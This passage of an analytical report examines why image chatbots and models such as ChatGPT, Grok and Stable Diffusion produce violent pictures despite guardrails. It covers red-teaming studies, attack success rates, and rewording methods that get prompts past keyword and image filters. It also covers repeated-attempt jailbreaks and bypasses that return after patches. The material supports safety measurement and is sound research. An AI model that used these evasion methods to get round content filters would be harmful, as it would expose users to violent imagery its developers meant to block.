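Android Authority's trial of Gemini comes closest to the neutral half of that test. Given the unaltered joke and no upload, Gemini generated several pictures. Most were strange but fairly harmless, but the site found the third too disturbing to publish. This suggests that dark pictures can appear without Mindgard's changes. But the trial was short and involved only one writer and a different chatbot. The site also didn't say whether the third picture was violent, and even the original joke wasn't perfectly neutral.

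If the violence depends on the added hints, it will mostly be seen by people trying to get violent images, rather than by anyone who copies the original joke.

### What the pictures can reveal about training data

Mindgard attributes the violent images to the models' training data. It argues that companies that train a model on offensive imagery can't expect guardrails to keep that material from resurfacing. Nightingale wrote that the dead woman in one of ChatGPT's pictures "is based on someone", or on a combination of murdered women. Garraghan was more cautious, telling Axios that different training materials could explain why Grok's pictures looked more stylised.

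Mindgard drew these inferences from the finished pictures and doesn't claim to have seen either company's training data. OpenAI loosened its broad filter on violent training pictures for DALL·E 3, so later models may plausibly have learned from some violent images too. But an image model can combine things it learned separately. It could produce a convincing victim from news photographs, film stills and medical pictures without having seen a photograph of a murdered woman, so the picture alone can't establish that it is based on a real victim.

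The contrast between ChatGPT and Grok could have other explanations. The two chat models may expand the same vague request into different descriptions, or the companies may have trained their image models to prefer different styles. Grok's filters may also have blocked its most realistic pictures and let the stylised ones through, in which case Mindgard was comparing the pictures that passed the filters rather than what the models tend to draw. The July post illustrates the contrast with two captioned pictures from each chatbot, far too few to tell these explanations apart.

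## How do testers look for failures, and how do they measure them?

Mindgard's pictures show that guardrails can fail, but not how often. Testers usually measure that with the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce forbidden content. To calculate it, they have to count attempts and set a rule for which pictures are forbidden.

### What users reveal

Users of a popular chatbot try far more requests than any team of testers could, and some post the strange results. Mindgard started from a joke that people were sharing. Following up these posts takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, but it depends on users sharing what they saw. Someone who gets a disturbing picture may not tell anyone, and someone who wants violent pictures has a reason to keep a working bypass private.

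Researchers can also count what users produce. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 pictures by Grok and 50,000 user requests. It found that 53% of the pictures contained people in minimal clothing, and also found Nazi and Islamic State material. It was mainly about sexualised images, so it is little help on gore. But a count like this can show how common a kind of picture is in real use, which a test with invented requests can't. The method only works where outsiders can see the pictures. Grok posts many of its pictures publicly on X, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so only OpenAI could do a full count of them.

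### Red teams inside companies

A company's red team can test a model before release. The team can also switch off individual safety layers to see what each one contributes, as OpenAI did in 2025. An outsider without the company's help can do neither, and usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the chat model or a filter.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Nibbler* that private red-teaming prevents the public from comparing failures and limits its say in what counts as adequate protection. They add that short-staffed teams often rely on automated methods, which miss subtle harms. They also note that OpenAI acknowledged that its early testing of DALL·E 2 had limited coverage of harmful images produced by requests with nothing explicit or suggestive in them. Mindgard found a similar failure in ChatGPT.

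### A public challenge: Adversarial Nibbler

Quaye and her co-authors, many of them at Google, ran a public competition called Adversarial Nibbler to find requests that looked harmless but produced harmful pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one request and 88 made at least one submission. Each request went to DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download. Participants saw up to 12 pictures without knowing which model produced each one, then chose a harmful picture and labelled the harm.

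The organisers received 1,518 submissions, each consisting of a request and a picture. Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals with safety training judged each submission. Participants and raters could assign more than one kind of harm to a picture.

| Kind of harm | Participants' own labels | At least 1 rater agreed | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
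| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |

The number of pictures counted as violent depends heavily on how many raters have to agree. Requiring three raters instead of one cuts the violent total by 45% but the sexual total by only 7%. This is good evidence that violence is harder to define than nudity, because the same raters judged both under the same procedure. The organisers defined violent imagery as "vivid, brutal and realistic acts of violence, blood, or injury", but this left each rater to decide what was vivid or brutal.

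The challenge was good at finding failures that nobody could explain. In half the submissions, participants said they had used no particular technique. Automated searches that start from known techniques could easily miss such failures.

Its coverage was uneven, though. Judging by website statistics, over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. One enthusiast tried about 7,000 requests and supplied more than a third of the submissions, so the organisers reduced that person's share in their analysis.

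Nibbler's results also can't provide a success rate for any model. Participants submitted about 1,240 of the roughly 12,000 different requests they tried, or about one in ten. But they submitted only what they considered harmful, they learned from earlier attempts, and each request had up to 12 chances to produce something bad. The organisers didn't publish a comparison of the models because they didn't want to advertise weaknesses and because the companies could have changed the models or filters during the competition.

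Human rating is also slow and expensive. The raters spent about five minutes on each submission. Replacing them with software would have changed the results, since the organisers' automated classifiers missed about 14% of the pictures the raters judged unsafe.

### Automated testing: ART

*ART* (2024) replaced the participants with AI models. One model generated requests, another analyzed the resulting pictures and suggested changes, and a set of detectors made the final classification. Each round took about 20 seconds, so a developer could repeat the whole test after every update, and no one had to see the pictures.

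The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion without safety filters, so their results show what the models tend to draw, and a product with working filters should do better. The system wrote 255 requests per model for each of seven kinds of harm. Four text detectors removed any that looked harmful, leaving between 224 and 237 violence requests per model. The model drew five pictures for each remaining request. A request counted as a success if any of six image detectors flagged any of its pictures.

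Under this rule, the success rates for violence were 78% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 72% for version 2.1 and 76% for the larger XL model. The stated aim was to protect ordinary users, but a system searching for violent pictures wrote the requests. They were ordinary only in that the text detectors did not flag them.

The researchers' comparison using captions of everyday photographs is a better guide to ordinary use. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 248 captions passed the text detectors, and 16 of them (6.5%) counted as successes. *ART* attributes those mainly to the detectors' sensitivity. Someone who asked the model for a harmless scene would therefore rarely have got a violent one, even without filters.

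The detectors also had a fairly low threshold for violence. The researchers attribute the high rates partly to pictures containing guns, wars and ruins, many of which OpenAI's rule on gore would allow. The six detectors also disagreed widely. Of the 1,185 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for the violence test, the most sensitive detector flagged 400 and the least sensitive flagged 16. Counting a picture as harmful when any one detector flags it gives the most sensitive detector a great deal of influence over the results.

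The researchers also tried some of the requests on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, which do have filters, and got some harmful pictures. They published examples but didn't report how often this happened.

### Newer tests

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, combined human and automated testing. They took 1,000 requests from Nibbler, including 250 from the violent category, and used four language models to expand the set to 27,650. Five older image models then generated more than 138,000 images from these requests. Collecting the original requests took months, while expanding them took about 12 hours and raised the number of places mentioned from 58 to 535. The expanded set can still have the same gaps as the original, and the language models may rely on stereotypes when writing about unfamiliar places.

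For requests in the violent category, the three detectors gave success rates of 20%, 26% and 38%. The two higher figures are nearly useless as measures of violence, because the 26% comes from a nudity detector and the 38% from a filter that compares pictures with 17 sexual concepts. Only the detector behind the 20% looks for violence, among other things, and it may miss a lot. When the researchers ran it on the pictures that Nibbler participants had submitted as harmful, it flagged only 18%, although that set included stereotypes and other harms that it may not recognise well.

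*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) used ART as a baseline for a newer automated method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ART's success rate across all kinds of harm was 45% when Google's Gemma 3 model judged the pictures and 34% with LLaVA Guard, a model built for moderating images. The rate was 1.6% with SafeSearch, Google's commercial image-screening service.

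The choice of judge even affected which method scored better. FLIRT, an older automated method, beat ART under Gemma and LLaVA Guard but did slightly worse under SafeSearch. Gemma is also an awkward judge for the new method because it guided that method's search. A system that gets feedback from one judge may learn to produce what that judge flags, including what it flags by mistake, so agreement from the other judges matters more.

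### Why success rates differ

The choice of requests can matter more than the choice of model. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent 669 requests to 11 current image generators, which refused an average of 2.45%. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%, and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05%. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, 16.5% of prompts about violence were blocked. The *FVH-Bench* requests were for pictures that cause harm through their use, such as false records or diagrams of dangerous procedures, and many contained nothing that a gore filter would detect, so the 2.45% is not a refusal rate for violent pictures.

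A refusal rate is also a poor measure of safety. GPT Image 2 refused most often, but 95% of the pictures it produced scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they delivered the harmful content. For Wan 2.7 Image, which refused least, the figure was 17%. Wan also followed the requests less faithfully, so its lower figure may partly reflect weaker drawing ability. AI models did the scoring, but Zhu and colleagues compared the scores for 300 pictures with human ratings and found close agreement, which makes these scores easier to trust than those of an unchecked detector.

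The number of tries can distort a comparison just as badly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from text chatbots in which one jailbreaking method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. Those figures don't show which method works better, because the first allowed 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the best-scoring one was harmful, while the second allowed only one response.

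The same researchers, who work at Microsoft, also sent Llama 2, an older Meta model, 160 requests from an earlier study without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, using settings that made the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, a judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 chances per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repeated attempts.

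A judge's errors matter most when real failures are rare. The expected measured rate is the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches, plus the rate of acceptable results times the share it wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's pictures are forbidden, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The expected measured rate is then 0.9% plus 4.95%, or about 5.9%, which is nearly six times the true rate because most of the flagged pictures are acceptable.

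A judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This could easily happen when comparing ChatGPT with Grok. A detector trained mostly on photographs might miss gore in Grok's stylised pictures and make Grok look safer than it is.

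Human judges don't remove the problem, because people disagree about what is harmful, and some of that disagreement is systematic. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of generated pictures from a diverse group and found that demographic groups differed in what they saw as harmful. A company can settle such disagreements for its own tests by writing a detailed rule, but another tester may reasonably choose a different one.

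### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a request has a fixed chance *p* of producing a forbidden picture on each independent try, the chance of at least one forbidden picture in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A guardrail that stops the request 98% of the time will therefore probably fail at least once if someone sends it 50 times, since 1 − 0.98^50 is about 64%.

A short run of refusals rules out little. By the same formula, a request that works 26% of the time would be refused ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten straight refusals therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%.

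| Tries | Highest success rate not ruled out if every try fails (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 64% |
| 149 | 2% | 95% |

Real attempts may not be independent. A refusal that stays in the conversation could make the next one more likely, and a company can change a filter partway through a test. A tester might therefore learn much less from fifty refusals in one conversation than the table suggests.

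Averages over many requests can mislead too, because some requests repeatedly produce failures and others hardly ever do. *ART*'s most sensitive detector flagged 34% of the pictures in the violence test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If every picture had had the same independent chance of being flagged, about 87% of requests would have produced at least one flagged picture in five. The actual figure was 78%, even counting flags from the other five detectors. Testers may gain little from repeating a request that has produced no flagged pictures, when a slightly different request may produce one at once.

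### Axios and Mindgard on Grok

This arithmetic helps interpret the conflicting results for Grok. Mindgard got the prompt to work, while Axios saw only refusals and didn't say how many. Three refusals would be consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, while 50 independent refusals would rule out any rate above about 6%.

Both accounts can be true. If the prompt worked 2% of the time, Axios would have had an 82% chance of getting only refusals in ten tries, and Mindgard would probably have got at least one picture in 50 tries. But a 2% success rate would hardly justify calling the prompt "almost a skeleton key". If it worked half the time, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be about one in a thousand, unless Grok's maker had changed something in the meantime. Because Axios didn't report how many times it tried the prompt, the refusals it got could be either weak or quite strong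 evidence against Mindgard's description.

Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, but this doesn't help much because it is true of any prompt with a success rate above zero, given enough independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything, and Mindgard's work is useful as such a proof.

Journalists can count their attempts too. *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that Reuters had nine reporters run dozens of controlled prompts in its test of Grok's sexualised images. The same approach would work for violence, and using several testers would make it less likely that a run of refusals was due to one account's history.

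## Why do guardrails let some violent images through?

Guardrails let some violent images through partly because each layer has only some of the information it needs to judge a picture. Another cause is that safety training covers fewer cases than the rest of a model's training and sometimes conflicts with it.

### What the words leave out

A prompt filter checks only the text of a request, so it can miss a request that leads to a violent picture without describing one. This can happen because the wording is indirect or because the image model adds injuries that the request didn't mention. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, 19% of the forbidden pictures in standard mode and 40% in thinking mode came from requests that the prompt layer passed and only the output layer caught.

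An output classifier can examine the picture, but violence takes many visual forms. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a small AI model recognised risky pictures. Given only a general definition, the model recognised 77% of the pictures of weapons and conflict. When the researchers told it what to look for in each picture, it recognised 96%. It recognised 92% of bloody pictures either way, perhaps because blood is easy to recognise. A chatbot's output classifier doesn't have a person describing each picture in advance. The test covered only risky pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the model would have flagged.

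### Meaning that builds up over a conversation

A guardrail that checks one message at a time can approve every step of a conversation that ends in a forbidden picture. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this by turning 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into several kinds of task, including a single written request and a series of edits over four turns. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 26.4% of the single requests and 31.3% of the conversations. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 44.0% and 53.9%. The intended picture stayed the same, so the form of the request probably explains most of the difference. The difference is modest, and both systems often failed on single requests too.

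Some open models appeared to do much better in conversations than on single requests. OmniGen2 produced harmful images for 55.8% of single requests but only 17.4% of conversations. Better protection is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model's risk scores imply that it hardly ever refused. It may instead have been unable to follow four rounds of edits well enough to produce the harmful image. All of these rates combine violence with other kinds of harm.

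### Parts that interpret a request differently

The chat model, the image model and the filters learned from different examples, so a phrase that one treats as harmless may have a clear visual meaning for another. Using a single model for text and pictures doesn't necessarily solve this. As a test for *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained Janus-Pro, an open model of this kind, to refuse to draw feet. When they used a rare expression for feet, only one of the trained versions ever refused. The models seem to have learned to refuse the usual word for feet rather than any request to draw them.

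This was a small experiment with one subject and one model. A commercial chatbot would also check the finished picture, and that check doesn't depend on what the user called it.

### Purposes that nobody can verify

OpenAI makes exceptions for news, history and art, but the chatbot can't check whether a user who claims one of these purposes is telling the truth. A better model might catch some lies, but only those that are implausible.

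None of the tests described so far isolates this weakness, so its size is unknown. Measuring it would require keeping the requested picture the same and changing only the stated purpose. Stricter refusals would reduce the problem, but in OpenAI's 2025 results the chat model's refusals more than doubled over-refusal, which suggests that stricter refusals would also block more honest users. OpenAI seems to accept some deception about gore in order to allow legitimate uses. It makes no such allowance for detailed weapons instructions, where a single lie could do far more damage.

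### Requests that leave the subject open

Mindgard's request about a missing picture didn't specify the subject, so the image model filled one in from its training. Ordinary vague prompts can have a similar effect.

Zhang and colleagues compared their own prompts with I2P, an older collection of much less clear prompts taken from a website where people share them. Across eight open image models, the I2P prompts produced risky pictures 32% of the time, compared with 74% for the newer prompts. The researchers attribute risky pictures from the older collections mainly to ambiguous wording and the models' randomness. The people who compiled I2P were looking for risky prompts, so the 32% rate doesn't apply to vague requests in general. Even so, a request that is too unclear to produce a particular picture reliably can still produce a harmful one fairly often.

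### How filters handled violence in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* contains 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. It divides violence into "weapons and conflicts" and "bloody content", and disturbing content into terrifying pictures and other disturbing pictures, such as those of decay or infestation. The definitions are broad. Any picture containing blood, even a medical one, counts as bloody content, so OpenAI's rule on gore would allow many pictures that the researchers count as risky.

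Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four filters, first separately and then together. Two filters checked the prompt and two checked the finished picture. The model generated two pictures for each prompt, and the prompt counted as a failure if at least one risky picture got through. The table gives the share of prompts that failed.

| Filter | Weapons and conflicts | Bloody | Terrifying | Other disturbing |
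|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 67.6% | 85.2% | 78.9% |
| Keyword list | 22.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| Text classifier | 11.0% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Image classifier strongest on pornography | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.7% | 78.9% |
| Image classifier strongest on other harms | 36.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 36.9% |
| All four | 18.1% | 11.2% | 18.2% | 26.2% |

The first image classifier cut the failure rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but barely reduced it for violence. A developer who tested the classifier only on nudity would think the product was well protected.

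The keyword list did surprisingly well, and the researchers conclude that risky prompts are generally easier to identify than risky pictures. However, they first rewrote the prompts to make the risky content clearer, then built the list from the most frequent risky words in those same prompts. Real users' wording would be harder to match with a keyword list, and in OpenAI's test the output layer did better than the prompt layer.

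One result for weapons also looks wrong. In the table, the four filters together let through 18.1%, while the text classifier alone lets through 11.0%. That can't be right if the combination blocks everything that any one of the filters blocks.

In a second test, the researchers reworded 50 prompts from each of the 14 subcategories using five automated methods designed to get past filters. The next table gives the failure rate for the original prompts, then the highest rate from any of the five methods.

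| Filter | Weapons and conflicts | Bloody | Terrifying | Other disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% → 76% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 62% | 2% → 38% |
| Text classifier | 4% → 32% | 20% → 42% | 2% → 34% | 20% → 48% |
| Image classifier strongest on pornography | 84% → 90% | 74% → 82% | 78% → 86% | 48% → 72% |
| Image classifier strongest on other harms | 30% → 50% | 8% → 14% | 24% → 40% | 48% → 68% |
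| All four | 0% → 12% | 0% → 6% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 26% |

Rewording prompts weakened the keyword list most, because the list can only recognise the words on it. The image filters let more risky pictures through, but most of those pictures got past without any rewording, so the filters were often poor to begin with rather than easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues describe the image filters as more susceptible to jailbreaking because they count all the risky pictures that got through, including those that needed no rewording.

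The combined filters held up much better than any prompt filter alone. They also held up better against violence than against explicit pornography, where the best rewording method raised failures from 0% to 48%. This suggests that violence is not always the harder category to filter. However, each subcategory had only 50 prompts, so the 6% for bloody pictures represents just three prompts.

The two tables show different pass rates before rewording. The combined filters let through 18.1% of weapons prompts in the full test but none of the 50 in the smaller one. A random sample of 50 would give that result only about once in 20,000 tries, so the effect of rewording has to be judged from the second table alone.

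These percentages are not estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022 and has no chat model that could refuse a request, and the filters are much simpler than OpenAI's safety reasoning model. In commercial products too, a filter's performance on pornography is probably a poor guide to its performance on violence. Those products probably also benefit from combining text and image filters.

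### Two causes in the training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why safety training fails in text chatbots.

The first cause is known as competing objectives. A developer trains a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harmful responses. These aims usually agree, but refusing some requests would go against what the model learned about following instructions or continuing text, and it sometimes gives a harmful response instead.

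Even during safety training, developers have to balance safety against the model's other abilities. The method behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, rewards responses that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from its original version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training. The model may therefore be able to process a request in a form that the safety examples never covered, and answer it as if it were harmless. When Wei and colleagues tested requests in one unusual format, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of them and answered only 3%. GPT-4, the more capable model, could process the format and answered 34%.

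When the researchers made 32 harmful requests without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. But for every request, at least one of 28 jailbreaks worked on each model. This way of counting favors the jailbreaks, since each request had 28 chances to succeed. The control tests are better evidence for the explanation. In two jailbreaks based on competing objectives, the researchers changed the feature that was supposed to create the conflict, and GPT-4's failure rate fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other.

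Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this confirmation is indirect, since they had no access to the companies' models or training data. They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because a larger model trained in the same way still has competing objectives and has more abilities for safety training to cover. They call for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they term "safety-capability parity", since a filter can't detect harm in a request it can't process.

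### What later research adds

Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for some failures were not well enough understood. It extended the explanation by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) supports the second cause but suggests a more fundamental problem than narrow training data. The researchers trained models to copy either a safe or an unsafe "teacher" in two settings, drone navigation and a language model doing customer-management work. Copying the safe teacher was about as easy as copying the unsafe one on the training tasks, but considerably harder on new tasks. If this also holds for chatbots, adding more examples of refusals will help less than hoped,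 because safe behaviour is harder to extend to new situations than unsafe behaviour.

Work on the first cause is more encouraging. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* finds that direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on people's preferences, is poorly suited to teaching refusals. The researchers instead trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, and separately trained it to forget harmful knowledge, which made it significantly more robust against many jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues were therefore probably right that the training objective matters more than the model's size, but developers can improve the objective without abandoning current methods altogether.

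### Does the explanation apply to pictures?

It applies fairly directly to the chat model, which is a language model that decides whether to fulfill a request. The evidence is more mixed for other parts of the system.

Mismatched generalisation affects models that take pictures as input. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four open models with harmful requests in text alone and with equivalent requests that included an image. The average refusal rate fell from about 58% to 26% when an image was included. The researchers concluded that the safety mechanism had failed, not that the images had made the harmful meaning harder for the models to recognise.

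*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) partly corrects this account. It also attributes most of these models' safety to text training, but finds that internal patterns linked to refusing harmful text carry over to images and video. Strengthening them raised one model's refusals in a video jailbreak test by 59.4%. Safety training therefore seems to affect how models process images and video more than their behaviour suggests, though the signal is often too weak to produce a refusal. Strengthening it can also cause over-refusal, because some harmless images push the model towards refusing too.

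Those studies tested image inputs. Lee and colleagues compared outputs and found that GPT-5 failed on 26% to 35% of tasks that produced images and 6% to 13% of tasks that produced text. Gemini 2.5 failed on 44% to 54% of the image tasks and 27% to 36% of the text tasks. These results are consistent with safety training that works better for text, but the text tasks used a different set of harmful descriptions, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves.

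Competing objectives are harder to find in an image model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it has no refusal training to conflict with other objectives. Developers face a related conflict when they try to make such a model safer. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger protection usually made its pictures worse. After one of the most protective changes, a score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell from 31.0 to 25.1. Another method reduced it only to 30.5, so the size of the conflict depends on the method.

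Sometimes the developer just paid less attention to violence. PixArt, another open model in the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, produced risky pictures for 21% of the explicitly pornographic prompts and 91% of the bloody ones. The researchers infer that its developers had built in protection against pornography but not much else.

### Do models understand intent?

Rumman Chowdhury also says, in Graphic Online's reprint of the BBC report, that "Models do not understand intent." Intent can mean what the user is asking for, even if they don't say it outright, or what they plan to do with the picture. Chowdhury is right in the second sense, but a human moderator reading the same messages often wouldn't know the user's plans either.

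In the first sense, the claim is hard to reconcile with the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which has to recognize what a request is leading to before it can substitute an acceptable picture. The mode's lower rate of forbidden pictures doesn't prove that reasoning was responsible, because OpenAI credits the training and some of the test prompts may have been quite explicit. Many users also didn't have this mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, only paying subscribers could use it, while free users got the standard mode.

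Tests on text give Chowdhury more support. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests stated in full with the same requests split into fragments that the model had to piece together. When the requests appeared without other text, the models on average responded safely to all of the explicit ones but to only 52% to 60% of the fragmented ones. Some models did much better than others. So current models can often respond safely when a harmful aim is unstated, but far less reliably than when it is explicit.

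More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *MortalMATH* (2026) gave models maths problems from users who were also describing an emergency. Reasoning models tended to carry on with the maths, while a Llama model stopped to address the danger. The researchers suggest that training rewarded the reasoning models for finishing solvable problems and rarely for stopping. This looks like another case of competing objectives, so a model can reason at length about a task and still ignore what the user's words imply.

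Chowdhury's claim therefore understates what current models can do, but it is a sensible warning against relying on them to do it every time. We can't tell from refusal rates whether models understand intent as people do.

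## Why do blocked bypasses come back?

When violent pictures reappear after a company announces that it has blocked a jailbreak, people tend to say that the bypass has come back, a phrase they use for four different events. Someone may have found a variant, a slightly changed request that exploits the same weakness. A new model may block less than the one it replaced, which is a regression. Another company's product may have the same weakness. Or the first company may have changed its rules to allow the pictures.

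Each event calls for a different response. The difference also affects who is to blame, because in most of the documented cases the weakness had been there all along and the company had blocked only one way of reaching it.

### Variants: what Microsoft blocked and what it left

In late 2023, Microsoft's Image Creator produced violent pictures of political figures and members of ethnic minorities, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*. The tool ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and the artist Josh McDuffie had designed a prompt to get past its guardrails. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) made the story widely known.

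McDuffie had already submitted the prompt to a Microsoft programme that rewards reports of flaws in its AI. The Decoder reports that Microsoft rejected it as not a security vulnerability and blamed people who used the system "in ways that were not intended". Blaming users makes recurrence more likely, because the company can then block the prompt without seeing any underlying weakness to repair.

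In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, which also used OpenAI's technology. While testing the tool's safety, he had found problems that included images of teenagers with assault rifles and sexualised women in violent scenes, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Jones accused the company of keeping the tool available despite his repeated warnings.

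Microsoft then began blocking terms, including "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty", according to GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*. The first two name the sides of the American abortion debate and the third is slang for cannabis, so none of them describes violence. Blocking them stopped the requests that had embarrassed Microsoft, along with harmless ones such as a request for a campaign poster, but someone could still describe the same scene in other words.

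Some of the company's changes went beyond blocking single words. The Decoder (2024) found that the tool now refused to show children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations would get them blocked. But it still produced violent car-crash scenes. Jones had used a road accident as an example in his letter, where he wrote that the tool could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user" (quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*).

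A list of forbidden words can't fix that problem. If the model adds the harmful content itself, the request contains no suspicious term to block, and banning all mentions of road accidents would stop people from making road-safety posters. Some of the remaining crash scenes may also have been what the user wanted and what the rules allowed. The Microsoft case is therefore mostly an example of a weakness that was never repaired. There is no sign that the tool stopped adding violence to innocent requests and later started again.

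OpenAI's first patch for Mindgard's missing-picture request in 2026 seems to have been similar, since Mindgard said small further changes got around it, according to MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report. It can be hard to tell a variant from a new bypass, because almost any two jailbreaks have something in common. A practical test is whether one repair would have stopped both. If ChatGPT had always asked for the missing picture, Mindgard's original request and the reworded ones would all have failed, so the reworded ones are variants.

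The complaints of 2023 and 2024 concerned an OpenAI model behind the filters Microsoft had at the time, so they don't show how Microsoft's tools behave today. Microsoft now has its own image models. *Новое поколение Nano Banana устраняет самую большую проблему*, a Channel 24 report on a Google release, mentions one called MAI-Image-2.6. The complaints are still a good record of how a company responded to a known fault.

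### Regressions: White Circle's comparison of old and new models

A company usually replaces its image model within a year or so, and a patch that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security firm White Circle, measured how often an automated search could get forbidden nude pictures from commercial image models. Each attempt sent one request three times and succeeded if at least one of the pictures was forbidden. The firm later tested two newer models, and the entertainment news site EURweb reported the results, citing another outlet, Startup Fortune.

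| Model | Nudity | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.5% | 20.9% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | 20.7% | — |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare (OpenAI) | 7.8% | — |

Both newer models failed on nudity more than twice as often as their predecessors. The paper confirms the figures for the three older models, and its nudity figures count only pictures that human reviewers judged explicit. The evidence for the two newer models is weaker because it comes through news reports. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, supports the direction of the change by saying that White Circle found both newer systems considerably easier to bypass, but it gives no rates.

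The size of the increase depends on whether people also checked the newer models' pictures. White Circle's automated judge was much less strict than its human reviewers, so if the newer figures come from the judge alone, they should be compared with the judge's scores for the older models. Google's rate would then have risen from 15.8% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7%, and OpenAI's from 5.1% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8%, neither of which is close to a doubling.

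Chance could also play a larger part than the percentages suggest. The paper's search was limited to about 500 requests per model, so GPT-Image-2's 3.3% represents about 16 successes. At the same scale, Flare's 7.8% would be about 39. Because the search adapts to each model and reuses whatever works, one lucky discovery can produce many successes, so luck could explain a gap that would be too large to blame on it if the requests were independent. In the earlier stage of the search, DALL·E 3 had a slightly lower failure rate than Nano Banana 2 (5.2% against 5.7%), but it did worse in the later stage, which supplied the figures in the table.

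### Did the newer models lose protection?

The older models also failed some of the time, so at least part of the weakness was already there, and White Circle's figures aren't evidence that a repaired fault returned. A regression in the strict sense would mean that requests GPT-Image-2 blocked now work on Flare. To show that, a tester has to send the same requests to both models.

OpenAI did this in its own tests and found no such loss. Flare let through half as many forbidden sexual pictures as Images 2.0 and the same share of violent ones. But OpenAI's percentages for sexual content could come from as few as 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and two for Flare. With that few failures, the test could easily miss a real change in either direction.

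OpenAI describes the increases it did find as minor and not statistically significant. In one category, which covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, failures rose from 2.45% to 3.27% with Flare, which could mean eight pictures instead of six.

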